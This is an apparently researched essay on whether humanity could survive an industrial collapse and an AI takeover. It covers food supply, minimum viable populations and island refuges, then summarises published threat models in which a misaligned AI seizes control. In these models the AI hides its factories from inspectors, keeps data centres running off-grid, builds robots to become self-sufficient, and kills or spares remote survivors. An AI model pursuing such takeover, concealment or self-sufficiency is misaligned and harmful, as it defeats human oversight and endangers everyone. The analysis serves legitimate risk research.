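Even if the world produced enough food in total, some continents would not have enough. Cole and colleagues estimate that without industry, North America would have 5,500 kilocalories per person a day and Oceania 7,400, while Africa would have 1,800 and Europe only 1,300. They propose moving 280 million people out of Europe and 160 million out of Africa. North America would take in 400 million of them, slightly more than the present population of the United States and Canada, and Oceania would take in the other 40 million.

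Abdelkhaliq and colleagues propose carrying them on existing ships refitted to run on wind, because they think moving people to the food would be easier than continuing to ship food to them without industry. Cole and colleagues say that the capacity to move people this way is about ten times what the plan needs. Ships returning from North America would bring grain for the people still waiting.

The number of ships may therefore matter less than the time it takes to refit and sail them. Cole and colleagues use 12,000 kilometres as a typical voyage, which would take 50 days at 10 kilometres an hour. They estimate that Africa's food stores would last only 1.7 months, about as long as the voyage. Before sailing, the ships would also need masts, sails and crews who could handle them. Passengers would have to reach a port without trains or buses, and ports would need food and water for the people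 waiting.

Cole and colleagues estimate that Asia would have 2,200 kilocalories per person a day, so they don't plan to move anyone out. But if its harvest were a tenth lower than they expect, Asia couldn't feed about 250 million of its people. Moving them too would increase the number they plan to move by more than half.

### What the optimistic view assumes

Cole and colleagues ask only what is technically possible and explicitly leave economics and politics for later work. Their plan depends on a great deal of cooperation. Farmers with a surplus would have to hand it over without much to buy in return, and owners of beef cattle would have to give up their feed grain. North Americans would have to accept huge numbers of newcomers while their own cities went hungry. It is unclear who would organise this without telephones or radio.

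They also assume that people could make ploughs and other tools from wood or from iron dug out of landfills. For pulling power, they count 1.4 billion cattle, or one for every 1.23 hectares of cultivated land, compared with one for every 7.4 hectares on a typical pre-industrial farm. The count includes dairy cows, beef cattle and calves that have never worn a yoke, so the surplus of working animals could be much smaller than these figures suggest. India, for example, has a shortage of working oxen.

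New farmers would also need time to learn. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that most of the people who would have to farm by hand don't know how and aren't used to the work. They expect this problem to be short-lived and say stored food could help cover it. But they estimate that the world's stores would last about four months on a nearly vegan diet with little waste. A beginner who missed the planting season could easily wait longer than that for a first harvest.

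Rodriguez guesses that 5 to 25 percent of survivors with no experience of farming or foraging could meet their needs from leftover supplies while they learned. If even 5 percent of the roughly 5.9 billion people who don't live on farms managed this, that would add almost 300 million people, close to the number of farmers in the central case. However, half of humanity has already died in her scenario, so each survivor has about twice as much stored food. In a sudden worldwide power failure, everyone would compete for the same stores from the first day.

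The two totals differ so much because they measure different things. The household calculation counts people who could eat with no help from strangers, using the land and skills they have now. Cole and colleagues estimate how many people the land could feed if nearly everyone worked together and the transition went well. Their result is a good reason to think that the land could feed more than the 363 million people in the central case, but it doesn't show that billions of people would live long enough to benefit.

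Preparation could bring the two numbers closer together. Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues (2017) claim in *Feeding everyone if the sun is obscured and industry is disabled* that even with most sunlight blocked, everyone could eat "given minimal preparation". For the milder case, Cole and colleagues want people to have the instructions before a disaster, because there may be no way to send them afterwards.

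## How few survivors would be enough for humanity to continue?

A few thousand people living close enough together to have children with one another would probably be enough, and some populations have grown from fewer than 50. More people would need to survive a worldwide catastrophe, because they would live far apart and many groups would die out. Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000. Even the low estimate of 65 million people able to feed themselves in later years is about 800 times the top of that range.

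### Minimum viable population

A minimum viable population is the smallest group likely to survive and reproduce over many generations. Biologists often set the threshold at a 99 percent chance of lasting 40 generations, which is about 1,000 years for humans.

Small populations can die out through bad luck alone. One epidemic may kill everyone, or a generation may include very few girls. Relatives also have children together more often, so more children inherit two copies of the same harmful gene.

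Researchers usually estimate the minimum by simulation. They might start with 200 animals and draw each year's births and deaths at random, with occasional disasters and lower survival for inbred young. They repeat this thousands of times and count the runs in which the population dies out. If that is more than 1 percent of them, they try a larger starting number.

The answer depends heavily on how likely survival must be and for how long. Brook, Traill and Bradshaw (2006) found that, across 1,198 species, the median population needed for a 90 percent chance of lasting 100 years was 1,377 individuals. *Estimates of minimum viable population sizes for vertebrates* gives a median of 5,816 adults across 102 species for a 99 percent chance of lasting 40 generations.

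Traill, Bradshaw and Brook (2007), in *Minimum viable population size*, collected published estimates for 212 species and converted them to that stricter standard. The median came to 4,169. Their conversion formula helps to explain why estimates range from about a hundred to several thousand:

ln(new estimate) = ln(old estimate) + 22.56 × ln(0.99 / P) + 0.44 × ln(40 / G) + 1.23 + 0.43

P is the chance of survival that the original study used, and G is the number of generations. The 1.23 applies only if the study left out inbreeding, and the 0.43 only if it left out catastrophes.

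Suppose a study that ignored inbreeding and catastrophes found that 100 animals had a 95 percent chance of lasting four generations. Requiring a 99 percent chance multiplies the number of animals needed by 2.5, and extending the period to 40 generations multiplies it by 2.7. Accounting for inbreeding multiplies it by 3.4, and accounting for catastrophes by 1.5. The same species would then need about 3,600 animals.

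The formula gives only a rough average, since it explains about 6 percent of the variation between estimates. Traill and colleagues also found that body size, generation length and other traits were poor predictors of the minimum population, so we can't work out a human figure from animals that resemble us.

The older 50/500 rule of thumb is based only on genetics. It sets minimums of 50 breeding individuals to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt in the long term. A population of N loses about 1/(2N) of its genetic variety each generation, so over 40 generations a population of 50 would lose a third of it and a population of 500 only 4 percent.

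N here is the effective population size, which is usually much smaller than the number of individuals alive because some have no young and others have many. Bradshaw (2014) argues in *We're sorry, but 50/500 is still too few* that conservationists should aim for populations in the thousands.

### Estimates for humans

Some of the lowest and highest estimates for humans come from research on spaceships that would travel for generations. *Computing the minimal crew* (2018) simulates a 6,300-year voyage and finds that 98 people would be enough for every simulated voyage to succeed, under strict rules about who could have children and with whom. When the simulation started with 25 couples and banned all inbreeding, about half the crews died out.

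*Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* recommends roughly 14,000 to 44,000 people even for a much shorter voyage of about 150 years, so that the crew would arrive in good health, not just survive.

Bradshaw (2019) modelled people living off the land in Sahul, the ice-age continent that joined Australia and New Guinea. Keeping the risk of near-extinction to about 10 percent required 1,300 to 1,550 founders, arriving either all at once or in groups of at least 130 over 700 to 900 years. The model is probably the best guide to survivors of a collapse, who would not follow a breeding plan either, though the first people in Sahul had far more game to hunt.

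### Pitcairn and other small beginnings

In 1790, nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled on Pitcairn, a remote Pacific island, with six Tahitian men, 18 Tahitian women and a baby girl. By the end of 1800, murder, suicide and illness had left only one of the men alive. Even so, Pitcairn had 193 people by 1856, when they moved to Norfolk Island (Benton, Stuart and colleagues, 2015, *‘Mutiny on the Bounty’*). Genealogists trace the islanders' descendants to nine sailors and 12 Tahitian women, plus three men who joined them in the 1820s.

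Having so few founders probably affected the islanders' health. *Variants in the human potassium channel gene (KCNN3) are associated with migraine* reports migraine in 25.7 percent of 600 people on Norfolk Island, about twice the usual rate. On Tristan da Cunha, an Atlantic island with seven main founders, 36 percent of people have asthma, according to *Cysteinyl Leukotrienes Pathway Genes, Atopic Asthma and Drug Response*. Both populations grew despite these illnesses.

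New Zealand had more founders, and its population grew for much longer. In *Reconstructing colonization dynamics to establish how human activities transformed island biodiversity*, Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues (2024) ran thousands of simulations of Polynesian settlement and kept those that best matched the archaeological record and the population in 1769, about 100,000 to 150,000. The best matches began with around 500 people in the mid-thirteenth century and grew by about 1 percent a year. At 1.05 percent, 500 people become 114,000 after 520 years. But the simulations only covered founding populations of 200 to 600, so they did not test whether 100 or 1,000 would fit better.

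*On the Number of New World Founders* (Hey, 2005) estimated from genetic data that the first Americans had an effective population size of under 80, though the actual number of people was probably several times higher.

These examples make survival look easier than it is, because colonies that failed left no descendants to study. Polynesians had lived on both Pitcairn and Norfolk Island before the mutineers' families arrived, but they had died out or left. The Norse settlements in Greenland probably had at least 2,000 people at their peak and lasted more than 400 years, but they were empty by about 1500.

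### Rodriguez's three cases

Rodriguez considers whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction, within about a generation. She leaves out extinction from a later, separate catastrophe or from a slow decline over centuries.

| People killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
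| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure and a severe nuclear winter, perhaps with biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere if half of humanity died. If it did collapse everywhere, she expects the survivors would fight over food until perhaps 10 to 100 million remained. One reader thought this collapse even less likely than Rodriguez did, because the surviving half could keep the best farms, oil wells and power plants running.

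In the 90 percent case, the cold would be much worse in the Northern Hemisphere, so farming might continue in places such as Australia and New Zealand. Rodriguez cites Denkenberger among the experts who don't expect humanity to fall below the minimum viable population even then. Denkenberger replied that he still thinks the probability of extinction is "non-negligible".

With 800,000 survivors, stored food would spoil before people could eat it all, so distance might be a bigger problem than hunger. If they lived in 80,000 groups of ten, each would be far too small to last alone. But if the groups were spread evenly over the world's land, each would have to search an area only about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Fear of infection might keep them apart for years, though Rodriguez doubts that thousands of groups would all avoid each other for a generation.

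Her range of 80,000 to 8,000 is a judgement rather than a model result. It is much higher than her minimum viable population of 100 to 1,000 people, mostly because she expects droughts, disease and failed harvests to kill off many of the groups. She spent only about an hour on each of the main questions in the 99.99 percent case, so the range could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### If every group has a 99 percent chance of dying out

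Rodriguez checks her judgements with a simple calculation. If each of n groups dies out with probability p, and no group's fate affects another's, then:

chance that all die out = pⁿ

Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently has a 99 percent chance of dying out. The chance that all the groups die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If the survivors instead live in 80 groups of 100,000, each with the same risk, the chance is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45 percent.

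Small groups appear much safer here because the calculation gives large and small groups the same chance of dying out. If a group of 100,000 consisted of ten separate villages of 10,000, each with a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance of losing the whole group would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. Eighty such groups would have the same 1 in 3,000 chance of all dying out as the 800 villages.

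The result is also very sensitive to p when p is close to 1. If each of the 800 groups had a 99.9 percent chance of dying out instead of 99 percent, the chance of extinction would rise from 1 in 3,000 to 45 percent. Nobody can estimate a group's chances that precisely. But Rodriguez is right that p has to be extremely high before hundreds of unconnected groups are likely to all die out.

### Causes that reach every group

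The calculation's least reliable assumption is that each group survives or dies out independently of the others. Rodriguez acknowledges that her method underestimates the risk of extinction if the groups' fates are linked. A nuclear winter, for example, would affect every group's harvest.

The simplest correction is to add a common cause, with probability q, that kills every group. If it doesn't happen, the groups survive or fail separately as before:

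chance of extinction = q + (1 − q) × pⁿ

The chance of extinction can never be lower than q, however many groups there are. The table keeps p at 99 percent.

| Chance of a common cause (q) | Extinction with 800 groups | Extinction with 80 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 45% |
| 1% | 1.03% | 45.3% |
| 10% | 10.03% | 50.3% |

With 800 groups, a 1 percent chance of a single cause wiping them all out makes extinction about 30 times more likely. Living far apart therefore protects humanity well against local failures, such as a drought or a village feud, but poorly against threats that reach every group.

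Many shared dangers would make survival harder but not impossible, and having more groups would still help against them. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a severe change in climate that raises every group's risk of dying out from 99 to 99.9 percent. The overall chance of extinction would be about 4.5 percent with 800 groups and about 0.003 percent with 8,000.

A single disease could cause extinction, but only if it reached nearly everyone and killed or sterilised almost all of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could do this alone. He cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90 percent of the Indigenous people of the Americas after Europeans arrived, which still left millions alive.

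Engineered organisms might be worse. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in normal life. They feared that such bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. The bacteria might therefore infect isolated villagers and destroy their crops.

ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. He also reports an estimate that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000, based on how long humans and their close relatives have existed. This suggests that natural events that could kill everyone are very rare, but it is little help in judging the risk from new weapons.

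Unlike a drought or a disease, a deliberate pursuer could look for the groups it had missed, so distance and small numbers might only delay it. Whether an AI would hunt survivors this way depends on its aims and abilities.

### Islands as refuges

One advantage of islands is that people can sometimes keep a disease out. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, Western Samoa let a ship with sick passengers dock and lost about a fifth of its people. American Samoa, roughly 100 kilometres away, enforced a quarantine and had no deaths from the disease.

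Boyd and Wilson, who also studied food growing in Palmerston North, looked for island nations that might survive a nuclear winter. In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter* (2023), they first checked which islands could still produce enough food, then compared them on other measures of resilience. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Solomon Islands and Vanuatu did best.

In a 2021 study, Nick King and Aled Jones looked for places where a complex industrial society might survive a global collapse. They considered farmland per person, local energy and manufacturing, and how easily a country could isolate itself. They judged New Zealand the best candidate and also chose Iceland, the United Kingdom, Australia and Ireland.

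These lists would probably look different for a loss of industry. The United Kingdom has nearly 70 million people and imports around 40 percent of its food. Iceland grows little grain, and its fishing fleet needs fuel. Vanuatu has much less industry, but most of its roughly 300,000 people live in villages, and many grow taro, yams and bananas by hand. If only 2 percent of the population survived, about 6,000 people would remain, which is more than most estimates of the minimum viable population.

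Rodriguez thinks extinction would be more plausible if nearly all the survivors lived in one small area, such as part of Australia, where a single disaster could kill them all.

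## Would survivors in remote places stop an AI from causing extinction?

Remote survivors would probably prevent extinction if an AI only brought down electricity and supply chains. Hundreds of millions of people might still be able to feed themselves, while the AI would lose its own electricity and spare parts. Distance would protect people less if the AI kept attacking survivors after the collapse. If it had its own industry and lasting, near-total control of the world, their survival would depend mostly on its goals.

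People who disagree about AI and extinction often have different cases in mind. An argument that works for a collapse alone may fail completely for an AI with lasting control.

### Too many people in too many places

In May 2025, Vermeer and his RAND colleagues Lathrop and Moon published their study of whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They tested their starting hypothesis, that humanity is too widespread to wipe out, against nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet.

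The hypothesis held up best against nuclear war, where the team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction. The team could not rule out extinction by disease or determine whether it was likely, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to reach them separately. Deliberate heating came closest to disproving the hypothesis, because a hot enough climate would make even remote places uninhabitable, but the team was unsure how an AI would help cause this.

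Vermeer concludes in Scientific American that it would be very hard but not impossible for an AI to cause human extinction. He thinks the AI would fail unless it aimed to cause extinction, controlled key physical systems, could persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and could keep running without human maintainers. The last requirement matters most for remote survivors, because his team expected that killing everyone would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

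According to the RAND study, a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so humanity could die out later even if enough people survived the first disaster for it to recover.

Forecasters have made a similar argument about dispersal. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and people with strong forecasting records estimated the chance of human extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant who thought the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people was perhaps the most common argument against extinction by AI. An AI would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million to get below 5,000. Uncontacted peoples alone may have about 10,000 members.

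The median specialist put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 percent, and the median forecaster at about 0.4 percent. Both groups' medians for an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity were four to six times higher, so most participants seem to have expected survivors even if AI killed a great many people.

Some forecasters added that an AI might ignore remote people because they would pose no threat, at least until they began to rebuild. This is reasonable, but an AI that didn't pursue them might still harm them unintentionally.

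### Could an AI outlast the collapse?

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues that an AI that still depended on humans would destroy itself by killing them all. Data centres need electricity from power stations that people operate and repair. Their specialised chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job.

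A very capable AI might work out how to do all this itself. But AI Impacts argues that the AI couldn't be sure of succeeding without practising, and that people would more easily notice an AI making chips or running a grid than one lying about its aims. It could instead persuade or force the right people to work for it, but it would need a lot of them, spread across the world.

The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and so wants to survive. An AI that didn't care about its own future might destroy everything anyway, much as some people commit murder-suicide.

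One reader objected that the essay overstates the difficulty because it doesn't seriously try to solve the problem from the AI's position. An AI could, for example, prepare some data centres to run without the grid. A server with eight AI chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so running it day and night would take about 120 large solar panels, plus batteries. If chips failed at random after an average of six years, about a fifth would still work after ten.

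Some AI systems might therefore keep running for years after the grid failed. But to kill people in thousands of remote valleys, an AI would also need machines that could get there, energy to move them and some way to repair them.

Robots could eventually remove this limit. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, discussed this in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems with enough robots, mines, power plants and chip factories to keep making copies of themselves if every human died. She argues that AIs would have to reach this point before killing the last people, or they would not survive either. In January 2026 she wrote that AI clearly lacked the necessary abilities, but might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

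Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, gives less than a 10 percent chance that this will happen within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks it may never happen. Cotra, who debates Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, suspects that software limits humanoid robots more than hardware does. Lee thinks the robots' hands are too clumsy and that the robots are too expensive to maintain.

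Lee and Cotra also disagree about how fast an AI could learn to make chips. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra expects companies to train AI on chipmaking jobs beforehand because automating them would be profitable. She also thinks an intelligent enough AI could learn unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

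Even good robots would take years to build in large numbers. Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. If no robots broke down, it would take a little over 13 years to build 100 million, the lower of two figures Lee mentions for replacing human workers. If output tripled every year, it would take nine years.

An AI might not need to be self-sufficient to take control, though. Lee can imagine an AI running a society in which people wearing cameras and earpieces did the physical jobs that robots couldn't. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, while Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough. The AI would have a reason to keep these workers alive, but it wouldn't necessarily have one to keep people in remote villages alive.

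Current AI seems to fall well short of this. The 2026 International AI Safety Report said that today's systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown, among other things. The recent cases Axios mentions of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously make loss of control more believable, but they are weak evidence that an AI could keep a power station running without people.

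### Control first, killing later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to reduce the risk of human extinction, thinks the RAND team used the wrong threshold, because an AI could take control by defeating resistance without killing everyone. The group's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, after which the Netherlands surrendered. The bombing killed about 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the country.

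The Observatory argues that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The group also sees no reason why a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would limit itself to the methods RAND considered.

The bombing of Rotterdam shows that relatively few deaths can make a country surrender, but the Dutch had authorities who could order their soldiers to stop fighting. Nobody could surrender on behalf of the Sentinelese, and after a worldwide collapse governments would lose contact with many villages. However, an AI might not need these people to surrender, because farmers with hand tools could not threaten it if it held all the factories and weapons.

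Distance would protect survivors less as time passed. A population of 360 million, the central estimate for later years, would have to halve about 16 times to fall to 5,000. If deaths exceeded births by enough to halve the population every ten years, this would take around 160 years.

But the argument depends on the AI staying in control. An AI that took power by wrecking the world's industry might run out of chips and parts long before it found every survivor.

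### Industrial growth without pursuit

An AI with lasting control could also kill people in remote places without looking for them, by making the whole planet uninhabitable. AISafety.info argues that a misaligned superintelligence, one with aims its makers and users did not intend, could expand its industry exponentially. It might cover the Earth with factories and data centres, raise surface temperatures with their waste heat, capture the sun's energy or take the planet apart for materials.

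Waste heat alone could become a problem if energy use grew fast enough. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts), and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Warming the planet by 10°C would take very roughly 6,400 terawatts of extra heat, or 320 times current energy use. Energy use would reach that level in about 290 years if it grew by 2 percent a year, or in just over eight years if it doubled every year.

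The oceans would delay much of the warming, and some people could probably survive 10°C of warming in the mountains or near the poles. But if industry kept doubling for another two years, it would produce four times as much heat. Ground-based solar panels would add less heat than other energy sources, since the ground already absorbs most of the sunlight they use. The most uncertain assumption is that industry could double every year, because no economy has grown nearly that fast.

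If industrial growth could kill everyone as a side effect, an AI could cause extinction without aiming to. Vermeer writes that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. But in the heating scenario, the AI has to hide its factories from human inspectors, which an AI with lasting control would not need to do.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a different reason in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which is that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and it might become a serious rival. That would be a reason to kill engineers or destroy their data centres, but hardly to pursue herders. His other argument, that an indifferent AI would use up the energy in sunlight and living things, applies to everyone.

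The table shows how far each argument applies in the three cases.

| Argument | Collapse alone | Collapse followed by further attacks | Lasting control |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are too dispersed | Strong, since many could feed themselves | Moderate, since distance delays the attacker | Weak |
| The AI depends on people | Strong for current AI | Strong until robots can maintain its equipment | Protects only useful workers, until robots replace them |
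| Control leaves unlimited time | Does not apply | Applies only while the AI can keep itself running | Strong if the AI wants people dead |
| Industrial growth kills everyone | Does not apply, since industry has stopped | Weak until the AI rebuilds industry | Strong if the AI doesn't care about people |

Further attacks after a collapse are the hardest case to judge. The AI would have to destroy the industry that people depend on while keeping enough for itself. It might have only a few years to act if it still needed human engineers and ordinary supply chains, but an AI with its own robots and factories might already be close to lasting control.

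### Why an AI might spare people

Even an AI with lasting control might let many people live. Ryan Greenblatt argues this in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. If misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power from humans, he expects that about 50 percent of the people then alive would die, and he puts the chance of human extinction within 300 years at about 25 percent.

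He mainly argues that an AI would lose almost nothing by sparing people. Doing so would probably delay its industrial expansion by less than a month. With that delay, it would forgo well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space, so even a very slight wish to keep people alive could be enough for it to spare them. An AI might acquire such a wish in training, or it might expect aliens who cared about humans to reward it for sparing them.

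Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, similarly argues in a reply to Soares that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than that on many goals they barely care about. But he thinks a war between AIs is the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover, because an AI that delayed its expansion to spare people could lose to a rival.

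Survivors might lose their farms or pastures. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a slight wish to spare people might destroy the natural world and keep them in a shelter.

His estimate of extinction has three parts:

| Cause of extinction, given takeover | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| A wish to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |
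| Total | 24%, rounded to 25% |

For industrial expansion, Greenblatt starts with an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a slight wish to keep people alive. He gives about a 15 percent chance that this wish isn't enough, for instance because the AI is impatient or makes a mistake. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.85 gives a 72 percent chance that people are safe from the expansion, which he raises to about 75 percent because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25 percent chance that a large share of people die, including a 15 percent chance that everyone does.

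Adding the three parts slightly overstates the total, because more than one cause could apply in the same case. If the causes were independent, the chance of extinction would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22 percent. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the guesses.

Greenblatt expects about 35 percent of people to die in the 75 percent of cases without extinction. Those deaths add about 26 percentage points (0.75 × 35) to the 25 from extinction, which gives his total of around 50 percent.

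Living in a remote place would mainly reduce the risk of dying in the takeover itself, which accounts for only 5 of the 24 percentage points. It would offer little protection from an AI that wrecked the planet or specifically wanted people dead.

Greenblatt's estimate depends heavily on the 85 percent chance that an AI would care at least a little about people. One reader put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. If the chance is 12 percent, Greenblatt's multiplication gives people only about a 10 percent chance of being safe from industrial expansion. Soares thinks that making an AI care a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as making it fully safe.

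Sparing people might also require an AI to give up a lot. A billionth of everything it could reach might still be a whole galaxy, and an AI that slightly liked having people around might prefer the galaxy. Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means being willing to give up that fraction, however large it is in absolute terms. This answers the objection only if AIs are likely to care in that way.

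In a comment on Soares's essay, Greenblatt gave a 50 percent chance that an AI would kill more than 99 percent of people after a takeover, then lowered it to about 20 percent.

### Levin's more divided forecast

John Clark Levin, who studies the future of AI, agrees with some of Greenblatt's approach but expects AI to kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone. He gives a 29 percent chance that humans go extinct or survive only as a tiny captive population, an 8 percent chance that AI kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills less than 1 percent.

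These three figures cover all possible futures, including those without an AI takeover, so Levin's 29 percent is not comparable with Greenblatt's 25 percent, which assumes a takeover. Estimates quoted in the press can be even harder to compare because, as Axios notes, some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others include loss of control.

Levin gives one estimate that assumes a takeover, with expected deaths of about 89 percent of humanity. He doesn't show the calculation, but a simple method reproduces it. If the 29 and 8 percent outcomes are takeovers and the 63 percent outcome is not, the chance of takeover is 37 percent. If nearly everyone dies in the 29 percent outcome and half of humanity dies in the 8 percent outcome, the expected share of people killed in a takeover is (29 + 4) / 37, or 89 percent.

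| Given an AI takeover | Greenblatt | Levin |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of people killed | About 50% | About 89% |
| Chance of extinction | About 25% | Up to 78% by the same method (29 / 37), including cases with a tiny captive population |

This method excludes takeovers that kill hardly anyone. If 10 of the 63 percentage points represented such takeovers, expected deaths given takeover would fall to 33 / 47, or 70 percent.

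Levin doubts that an AI would kill billions of people as a side effect and leave the rest alone. He argues that people who saw the planet becoming uninhabitable would fight back, and that the AI would then either lose or exterminate them. He also doubts that an AI would weigh tradeoffs as rationally as Greenblatt's argument requires.

He compares an AI takeover to an airliner crash. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of impacts would kill around half the passengers. He likewise thinks few combinations of an AI's abilities and aims would lead it to kill about half of humanity. But people, unlike passengers on an aircraft, are spread across the world, and epidemics have often killed a third or half of a population.

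Levin also expects survival to depend on defences that can fail suddenly, such as hospitals, power grids and armies. This is more convincing for cities than for villages that already manage without most of these defences. His argument about resistance is also weaker for remote people, because an AI would have little reason to fear herders who didn't know a takeover had happened. It could leave them alone as long as its industry didn't make their land uninhabitable.
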